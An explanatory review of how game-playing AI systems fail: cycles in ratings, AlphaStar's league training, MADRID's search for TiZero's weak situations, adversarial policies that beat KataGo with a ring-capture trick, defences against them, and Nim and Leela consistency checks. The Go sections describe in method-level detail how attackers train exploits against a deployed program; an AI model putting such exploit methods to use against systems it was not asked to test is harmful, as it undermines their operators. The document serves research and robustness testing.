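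In Blotto, a game from game theory in which players divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing towards the top. The method therefore does not find a spinning top in every game, which makes the positive results more convincing. But a cluster can contain only strategies that are in the table, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not guarantee an even sample. If the search programs produced fewer distinct players at the extremes, the top would look narrower than it is.

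### Chess and Xiangqi records

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) repeated the test on human games, because programs may not play like people. It used over a billion game records from two chess websites, sampling 120,000 games for each month on the larger site, Lichess. Individual players do not play each other often enough to fill a table of results, so the study grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. The score between two bands is the average result of games between their members, with each side playing white half the time.

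Besides Nash clusters, the study counted cycles of three, in which rating band A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If M is a table with a 1 wherever the row's band beats the column's band and a 0 elsewhere, the diagonal entries of M × M × M give the number of these cycles through each band. In every year from 2013 to 2020, both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of games. A rating band combines players with many different styles, so a cycle among bands does not show that any particular styles beat one another. Neighbouring bands are also almost equal in strength, and a tiny difference in their average score counts as one band beating the other. Where two bands had not played each other, the researchers used the Elo prediction. Those predictions contain no cycles, and missing games are most likely at very high and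 very low ratings, where there are few players. Some of the narrowing at both ends may therefore come from using these predictions.

In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). They also found the most cycling in the middle of the rating range. Their result has the same weaknesses, because they too used rating bands and filled gaps with Elo predictions, and it is based on far less data.

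The hypothesis implies that ratings should predict results between strong players fairly well. Among average players, a new opponent's style may matter more than a modest difference in rating.

### How self-play goes in circles

Cycles can distort a program's training as well as its rating. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors only by playing against the current version of itself, and begins by always choosing rock. It learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, so the program appears to improve steadily even though it is repeating the same three strategies.

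Keeping a varied set of opponents can prevent this. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the training opponents include a complete Nash cluster, any new strategy that beats all of them must belong to a higher cluster. They also simulated learning on their tables of results. They started with a set of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest available strategy that beat the current set on average. Small sets cycled through the same strategies. Sets above a certain size, which differed between games, reached the strongest strategies in almost all the experiments. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran the same simulation on their chess data, a set of 50 was enough.

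AlphaZero became very strong by training only against its latest version. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search helps here, because a program that looks ahead starts at a higher level of skill, where there are fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles to get caught in.

In Xiangqi, Li and colleagues report a cycle among three successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program. The first beat the second in 62% of games, the second beat the third in 54%, and the third beat the first in 63%. (The paper's text names the wrong winner in the last pairing, but the results form a cycle only if the third version won.) Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the 54% could easily be chance, and without that result there is no cycle.

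The researchers' own program, JiangJun, trained against a mixture of its earlier versions, weighted to form an equilibrium. To compare its exploitability with that of the ordinary self-play program, they trained an AlphaZero-style opponent against each. The opponent trained against JiangJun won 8.4% of its games, and the one trained against the ordinary program won 25.5%. But JiangJun also beat the ordinary program in 85% of their games, so part of the difference may come from JiangJun being stronger overall, not just from it having fewer of the weaknesses that cycles produce.

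### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. AlphaStar learned to play it in a group of agents that DeepMind called a league. According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), the league had three groups of agents, which all started by imitating human games. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent.

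The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They trained against themselves and all the frozen copies, so they had to remain able to beat old strategies. A second group, the main exploiters, trained only against the main agents, so each could specialise in a single weakness. Once a frozen copy of an exploiter joined the league, the main agents had to deal with the weakness it exploited. A third group, the league exploiters, trained against all the frozen copies to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

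After adding a copy of itself to the league, an exploiter could return to its starting point, the agent that imitated humans, and look for a different weakness without first unlearning the strategy it had just found. In the spinning-top model, exploiters widen the range of strategies at the main agents' level, which is what the theorem about complete clusters requires. Nobody can check whether the league ever contained a complete cluster, so the theorem explains why the method might work but does not guarantee that it did.

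In online games against people, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players and reached Grandmaster level with all three StarCraft II races, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar played on the official server, with the same maps and conditions as human players (DeepMind, 2019).

The ranking helps predict how AlphaStar would do against a typical opponent on that server. The league also provides some evidence about opponents who target its weaknesses, because the main agents had already played against programs trained to beat them. But those programs all started from human-like play and had limited training, so an opponent that starts from a different style of play or trains longer may find a weakness they missed.

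### Searching for situations in simulated football

A program may also play badly in situations that its usual opponents rarely create. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for such situations. The researchers tested it on TiZero, the leading program for an eleven-a-side football simulation, which had trained for 45 days on a large computing system.

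A situation here consists of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. MADRID lets another program, called the reference policy, play from that situation against TiZero. It then lets TiZero take over the reference policy's side and play against itself. The score V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the other team scores and 0 if neither does within 128 steps (a full game has 3,000). The estimate of TiZero's regret, meaning how much worse it does than it could have done, is

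V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

The estimated regret is 1 if the reference policy scores where TiZero would not have, and 2, the maximum, if TiZero would have conceded a goal instead. True regret compares TiZero with the best possible player, so the estimate is a lower bound, apart from random error.

MADRID divides the field into 160 areas according to where the ball starts, and keeps one situation per area for each of 51 reference policies. Of the policies, 48 are earlier versions of TiZero and three are simple programs that come with the simulation. MADRID starts with random situations, then repeatedly picks one, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and measures the regret over four repetitions. If the new situation has a higher regret than the one stored for its area, the new situation replaces the stored one.

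In random situations, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. In about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% the weaker policy scored against it. These situations covered the whole field.

In recordings of the games, TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker dribbling slowly could get past three defenders. It also shot from narrow angles when a teammate was better placed, where even the easiest built-in program would have passed.

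The percentages probably overstate how bad TiZero's play is. The simulation involves chance, and a search that keeps the highest of many four-game averages will tend to keep lucky ones. The recorded mistakes are more informative because several follow a pattern that an observer could expect to see again.

MADRID can therefore help predict what TiZero will do if an opponent creates one of these situations. It does not measure how often that will happen, because the search can place the players anywhere, while an opponent has to reach those positions through play. The slow-running attackers are the most worrying case, because any opponent can choose to run slowly.

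## Go: opponents trained to defeat one program

An adversarial policy is trained only to defeat one particular system. Researchers have trained such policies against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The policies exploit a weakness in KataGo through legal play and beat it in nearly every game, although they lose to human beginners.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

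KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Its search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 or more visits per move.

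### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network, the adversary, by having it play against KataGo, whose network they kept fixed. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

Like KataGo, the adversary looks ahead before it moves. Whenever it is KataGo's turn in the lookahead, the adversary draws a move from KataGo's network instead of assuming, as a program in self-play can, that its opponent would choose the same moves as itself. The attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone who downloads the program can do, but does not need to see its weights.

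An adversary that never wins has little to learn from, as Timbers and colleagues found in chess. Wang's team therefore trained their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. Once the adversary could beat the newest network, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

The first adversary took about 20 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor) to train, or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Under the scoring rules in these games, uncaptured stones count as alive, even if they are doomed. The adversary held one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's areas. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost its territory because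 the scattered stones were still there. KataGo made this mistake in 247 of 250 sampled games. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134 points on average, when one more pass would make it lose by 86.

Human players would remove the doomed stones before counting. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, therefore object that KataGo won these games by any realistic judgement. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained with these rules, among others, and that they had set it to play by them. The trick stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits. Wang and colleagues also added a rule by hand that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost every game. So they trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule, and it won by a method unrelated to passing.

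### A ring that KataGo judges safe

In the cyclic attack, the new adversary begins by placing a few stones in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds them, and they look dead. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the adversary slowly builds a wall around the outside, so the ring has enemy stones on both sides. When the adversary fills the ring's last liberty, KataGo loses the whole ring and the game.

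KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first, but its network rates the ring as safe, so it plays elsewhere. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the adversary began placing the inner stones on move 20 and encircling the ring on move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. The expert thought someone with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

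This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, 14% of what KataGo's training took. A version with about half that training already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The table gives the finished adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
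| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so their margins of error are about 11 and 12 percentage points. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary itself plays at the level of a novice. A member of the team who had barely played Go beat it as both Black and White. The researchers also let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server. After a month and more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but the researchers doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much.

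Amateurs therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. A rating based on games against people would have predicted that the adversary had almost no chance against KataGo. The spinning-top hypothesis allows for exceptions of this kind.

### Whether more search cures the weakness

A program that searched far enough ahead would find the capture, so more search should help. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win its game. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

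Those ten positions came from an older adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The finished adversary had trained against far more search, and KataGo had to look further ahead to avoid losing to it. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the older games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

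Search is a weak remedy because it relies on the same network that makes the error. Lan and colleagues point out that search becomes far less efficient when the network gives the right move a very low probability. As long as the network rates the ring as safe, search doesn't reveal the danger until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, which an adversary can learn to delay.

Search may make such errors harder to notice in ordinary games. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), a dissertation that examined AlphaZero's networks, found failures that search had hidden. Someone who tests only the complete program could miss a fault that appears when an opponent steers the game into positions where search doesn't correct it.

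The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits in its own search, and searching more did not help. This suggests that it wins through a learned plan rather than deep calculation.

### People and other programs

If the attack is a plan, a person should be able to learn it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine then beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

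The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even that is remarkable for a novice, since a weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were often wrong, whereas a person who understands the plan can adjust it when an opponent plays differently.

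Several teams built and trained these programs separately, so the weakness is not specific to one training run. A weaker player can also predict it. Pelrine could not have predicted KataGo's next move in most positions, but he knew how it would respond to a ring of stones.

Versions of KataGo differ in how vulnerable they are to the attack, and stronger versions are not always less vulnerable. An early, much weaker network often survived attacks that worked against the newest. The team's expert concluded from the early network's games that it also failed to detect the trap, but it played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group.

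### What is known about the cause

Wang and colleagues compared how KataGo's network processes pairs of nearly identical positions. In one position of each pair, KataGo's stones form a closed ring. In the other, the researchers moved or recoloured one or two stones to break the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. The two positions should have received nearly the same evaluation, but many versions of KataGo rated them very differently. This is good evidence that the closed ring itself causes the error, rather than some other oddity of the adversary's play.

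The researchers then looked for where in the network the two positions begin to look different. Each of its roughly 40 layers contains 256 channels, and each channel assigns a number to every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. These channels did not react when the researchers changed a stone in a ring that was already broken. The same channels also differed between the 2022 network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. But they may only reflect an error that arises in an earlier layer, because the two networks already differ noticeably around layer 21. The finding shows roughly where the error is visible, but not what the network computes wrongly.

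The explanations for that are guesses. Wu suggests, though nobody has tested this directly, that information about liberties passes from stone to stone through the network. In a ring, that information would come back to where it started, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and overestimate how many the group has.

A related suggestion from Wu is that the type of network is responsible. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches, and it may have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. A third guess is that a program trained only against copies of itself may never learn to build or attack rings, so its games would not expose its errors in judging them.

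### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness and trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how those adversaries did, along with an earlier result by Wang and colleagues against the May 2023 network. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any older adversary it started from, with that used to train the defended program.

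| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
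| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Training on attack positions.** From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions that he had picked by hand, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The defence worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search and none of 400 at 1,600 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% at 4,096 visits. It also became more specialised, as its win rate against the original 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

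Tseng and colleagues also tested adversaries against later KataGo networks. After further training, one adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training, but the May 2024 network still lost 56% of its games to another adversary at 65,536 visits. At equal visits, the attackers did better against the later network than against the earlier one. The two attackers had trained differently, so this does not mean the extra training made KataGo weaker.

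They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo would need to take one stone back, but this would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The exchange brings a dead group of the adversary's back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack worked at 512 visits but became less effective with more search.

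**Repeated rounds.** In each round of the second defence, the researchers trained the 2022 version of KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. After each round of this training, KataGo won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just faced, given 256 visits. After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

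To test the program against an attacker that had not taken part in the rounds, the researchers trained a new one, starting from an early adversary that did not yet use rings. The new attacker still learned a ring attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make some attacks harder. But the defence also weakened the program's play, and the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended version with 4,096 visits on each side. Continuing for many more rounds would take a lot of computing, because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

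**A different network.** Finally, the researchers replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board to each other directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play, and by their estimate it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never met it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After about 410 more GPU-days of training, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. (The 467% in the table is so high because it includes the original adversary, which had taken four times as much computing as the transformer.)

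Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks don't cause the weakness and that self-play is a more likely cause. The first conclusion is a little too strong. The experiment shows that changing the type of network isn't enough to remove the weakness, but their transformer had far less training than KataGo, and they mention a separate project in which a hybrid of the two types was less vulnerable to ring positions than a convolutional network. They infer the role of self-play from what the affected programs have in common, since no one has trained a comparable Go program by another method and attacked it.

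A person would see all the ring attacks as the same. The rings differ in size and position, and the stones inside them differ in shape, but capturing the inner group works against every ring. The defended programs learned to handle the rings they had trained on but failed against slightly different ones. An observer could therefore predict that a new ring attack would succeed without knowing what the ring would look like.

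The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. There appear to be no published attacks on the networks of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown whether they still have the weakness. Beating an old adversary would be poor evidence that they don't, because the earlier defended networks also did that and still had the weakness.

### Adding stones that should not matter

Lan and colleagues tested stability without an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether a program still chose a good move.

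The difficulty is deciding which stones make no difference. The researchers used a strong program with 800 simulations per move as an examiner. If V(s) is the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning from the original position s, and s′ is the altered position with the same player to move, the two count as equivalent when

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η,

where η is a small threshold. When they added two stones, one of each colour, each stone on its own also had to be worth no more to its owner than passing. In Go they placed the stones only inside territory that one side already controlled, so that people could check the result. The examiner might itself be misled by the new stones, so the researchers also made it consider the move that was best in the original position.

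An alteration succeeded if the program played well in the original position and clearly worse in the altered one. Against four programs without search, the method found successful alterations in over 90% of cases. In 58% of a set of games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, it found at least one pair of stones that led KataGo, using 50 simulations per move, into a losing move. A randomly chosen pair would do harm much less often. Amateur players who checked a sample of the examples agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior.

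Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves as input, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen to play a pointless move. An opponent who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have much easier ways to win. This is a fair objection to treating the test as an attack, but the test is still a useful measure of stability, because KataGo's choice of move can depend on extra stones that a person would know to ignore. Some of the effect may come from the strange move history, though, and more search makes harmful stones harder to find.

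### Whether rare positions matter

Large rings are very uncommon in normal games. KataGo had been public for about three years before the attack, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in that time. KataGo's past results are still a good guide to how well it will do when someone uses it to review ordinary games.

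The same rarity explains why those results did not reveal the weakness. If a ring decided one game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every such game, its win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points, which no tournament could detect.

But how often a position comes up depends on who is playing. The team's expert examined ten games that the ring adversary had lost, and in every one it had still created a ring, or a ring missing one stone. Pelrine created one against a program that started with nine extra stones. Anyone who knows the attack and wants to win can make the rare position common, and KataGo's own moves help to build it. The reply that such positions are rare is stronger for the altered positions in the Lan experiments, because no opponent can place KataGo's stones.

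## Nim and chess: checking moves against known answers

Lan and colleagues relied on a stronger program to decide which Go moves were good. Nim doesn't require this, because a short calculation gives the best move in every position. No such calculation is known for chess, but its rules imply that certain positions must have the same value, so a program that values them differently has misjudged at least one of them. Researchers can therefore test strategies in both games without an opponent.

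### The winning rule in Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. The players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and adds them without carrying, an operation called XOR. Each digit of the result is 1 if its column contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

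Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The left column has two ones, the middle column has one and the right column has two, so the sum is 010, or 2. The player to move wins by leaving a sum of 0. Taking 2 from the heap of 3 does this, because it leaves 1, 4 and 5 (001, 100 and 101), and every column then has an even number of ones. No other move works, because the heap of 4 would have to become 6 or the heap of 5 would have to become 7, and players can only remove counters.

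Any move from a position with a sum of 0 changes at least one binary digit of one heap's size, so the sum is no longer 0. From any other position, at least one move makes the sum 0. The empty board has a sum of 0, so a player who leaves a sum of 0 every time eventually takes the last counter.

The rule for winning Nim depends on parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Neural networks have trouble learning parity from examples because changing a single digit reverses the answer, and seeing only part of the input gives no clue to it. In chess, you can usually get some idea of who is ahead from half of the board, but in Nim, covering one heap can make the others useless for telling who is winning.

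### What self-play agents learned

In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Nim. The smallest board had five heaps, of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The second board added a heap of 11, and the third also added a heap of 13. The three boards have 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 possible positions, far fewer than chess. The agents combined a neural network with a search of 50 to 100 simulations per move.

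The agents' ratings against their own earlier versions rose on all three boards, although the seven-heap rating levelled off after about 420 training rounds. But when checked against the winning rule, the network's preferred move was right in roughly 40% of positions on five heaps, and its choices on seven heaps were hardly better than random.

The network's estimates of who was winning were right 90% of the time on five heaps, just over 60% on six and about 50% on seven. Even the 90% is weak evidence of learning, because only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions have a sum of 0, which means the player to move is losing. Always predicting a win for the player to move would also be right 90% of the time. On seven heaps, the same prediction would be right in about 94% of all positions, far more often than the trained network was.

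The networks did best on positions that had come up often. For the starting positions with five and six heaps, they gave a winning move a probability above 92%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of nine, and the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8. Search did not correct the error. Only about nine of more than 4 million simulations tried the winning move.

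Search can help when the network is less sure of its mistake. In a six-heap position where the network's favourite was a losing move at 47.4%, the winning move had 0.3% of the search's visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after 4 million. At the start of the seven-heap game, the network gave all moves nearly equal probabilities, and 4 million simulations were not enough to single out a winning move. Two of the three winning moves had only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. (The paper names the wrong third move. By the rule, it is to take 3 from the heap of nine.)

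Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose the board has one heap of two and 100 heaps of one. Taking the whole heap of two wins, because the players then take the 100 single counters in turn, starting with the opponent, and the first player takes the last one. An agent that has memorised this one move is a champion. An expert must also know that if the heap of two is still there later in the game, it should take both counters when the number of single heaps is even and one when it is odd. Both agents make the same winning first move, so they can't be distinguished by playing matches from the starting position.

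### Separating parity from reinforcement learning

The agents might have failed because parity is hard for networks, or because self-play gave them poor training data. Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments on the five-heap board to find out which.

In the first, they replaced the network with two tables, one storing move probabilities for each position and the other its estimated value. A table does not have to find a rule that connects different positions. Trained the same way, the tables reached about 80% accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the network. Self-play and search had therefore produced useful information about the right moves that the network failed to learn. The tables had no such advantage in estimating who was winning.

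The second experiment changed the rules so that parity no longer mattered. One player could take only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player who cannot move loses, so the best plan is to take one counter at a time to make the supply last. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training.

The table experiment is the stronger evidence because it changes only how the agent stores what it learns. In the altered game, "take one counter" is always a best move, which makes the game easier in every respect, so the network's success there does not show that parity in particular was the obstacle. Both experiments used the smallest board, where self-play can visit most positions many times, so they cannot rule out that poor training data adds to the problem on seven heaps, where the agents did worst.

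Zhou and Riis used one type of network, and they do not claim that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. Their network processes the heaps in order, even though the order makes no difference to the game. The network's input also matters. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a web page about Riis's later work, reports that a network given only the current board stays near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn the game.

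Knowing the previous position allows a shortcut. Suppose you leave heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and your opponent reduces the heap of four to two. The sum was 0 before that move, so the new sum depends only on the heap that changed and is 4 XOR 2 = 6. You can restore 0 by changing the heap of five to 5 XOR 6 = 3, without counting the binary ones in all the heaps. This works only if the earlier sum was 0, so the shortcut by itself would help an agent keep a winning position but would not make it an expert.

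### How far the Nim result carries over

Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, provided the player who makes the last move wins. Zhou and Riis therefore expect the same difficulty in all impartial games. The theorem makes this plausible, but they trained agents only on Nim, and a network may learn the size of the equivalent heap more easily in some games than in others.

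Chess and Go are less like Nim, because each player has their own pieces or stones and part of the board usually gives some information about the whole. But parity does matter in some chess endgames, where having to move is a disadvantage. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. However, the network correctly evaluated the resulting positions, and the search found the winning move almost at once.

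In another position, from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. This is a serious weakness in a very strong program, but the paper does not show that parity caused it. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), which announced the journal publication, says the results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go. The failure rates in Nim cannot be used to estimate failure rates in those games, but there too a program can win often and improve steadily against its earlier versions without having learned the rule that determines the right move.

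### Checks that need no right answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a way to find mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. They look for inputs x₁, x₂, … with a relation P that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers. A program f is consistent if, for all such inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For example, P could be that two chess positions are mirror images, and Q that their values are equal.

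If the program's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, however strong the program is. When two evaluations should be equal but differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more. The check does not show which one. A wrong evaluation does not always lead to a bad move, since a program may overrate all its moves equally and still choose the best one.

Passing a check proves much less than failing one, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass any check that compares evaluations. If KataGo misjudged a ring of stones and its mirror image equally badly, a mirror test would not reveal the weakness.

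Success on one check may not carry over to another either. In a separate forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to answer each question together with its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to one, and the share of cases in which their sum was off by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of questions whose answers differed by more than 0.2 between wordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only five of 104 questions and could be chance, but there was no sign of a general improvement.

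### Leela's evaluations

Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). A difference of 0.5 on this scale equals a quarter of a point when a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

The first check mirrors a position so that each player has the other's pieces and situation, which should leave the chances of the player to move unchanged. The second rotates or reflects the board. This makes no difference if neither player can castle and there are no pawns, which move in only one direction. The third uses positions with a single legal move. Playing a forced move cannot change who is winning, so the evaluations before and after it should match after adjusting for whose turn it is.

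In the fourth check, the researchers play the move that Leela recommends. Leela's evaluation should hardly change, because it should already reflect good play by both sides. The researchers do not count small shifts as failures, since the outcome naturally becomes less uncertain as the game goes on.

The table shows how often the difference between two evaluations exceeded a given size when Leela examined 400 positions per evaluation.

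| Check | Positions tested | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected, no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures were rare. A difference above 0.5 occurred in about 180 of the pawnless positions and after about 120 of the recommended moves. The pawnless positions were a harsher test because the researchers generated them at random and recorded the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections. The other checks used positions from master-level games and made one comparison for each position.

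Some of the rare failures would decide a game. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

More search made Leela more consistent. For recommended moves, the share of differences above 0.25 fell from 11.2% when Leela examined only one position to 0.2% at 400 positions and 0.03% at 3,200. Between 400 and 3,200, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold, so each doubling of the search removed roughly 30% to 47% of them. The test positions came from human games, and an opponent who seeks out positions that Leela misjudges may find failures more often than these rates, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

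Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for such positions. It starts with 1,000 random pawnless positions and keeps those for which Leela's evaluation changes most when the board is turned upside down. It then swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats the process. With Leela examining 1,600 positions per evaluation, its two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of randomly generated positions. In three runs of the algorithm, the share was between 0.2% and 0.5%. Since the algorithm makes new positions out of old ones, some of these failures may be close variants of one another.

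The researchers also tested two versions of Stockfish, giving each enough search to match Leela's strength. One evaluated positions with a neural network and the other with features designed by human experts. Both were consistent most of the time, but both failed each type of check in some positions, so these failures can occur without a learned evaluation. Stockfish is more likely than Leela to rate a position as a certain win or loss, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

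### Language models on a rotated board

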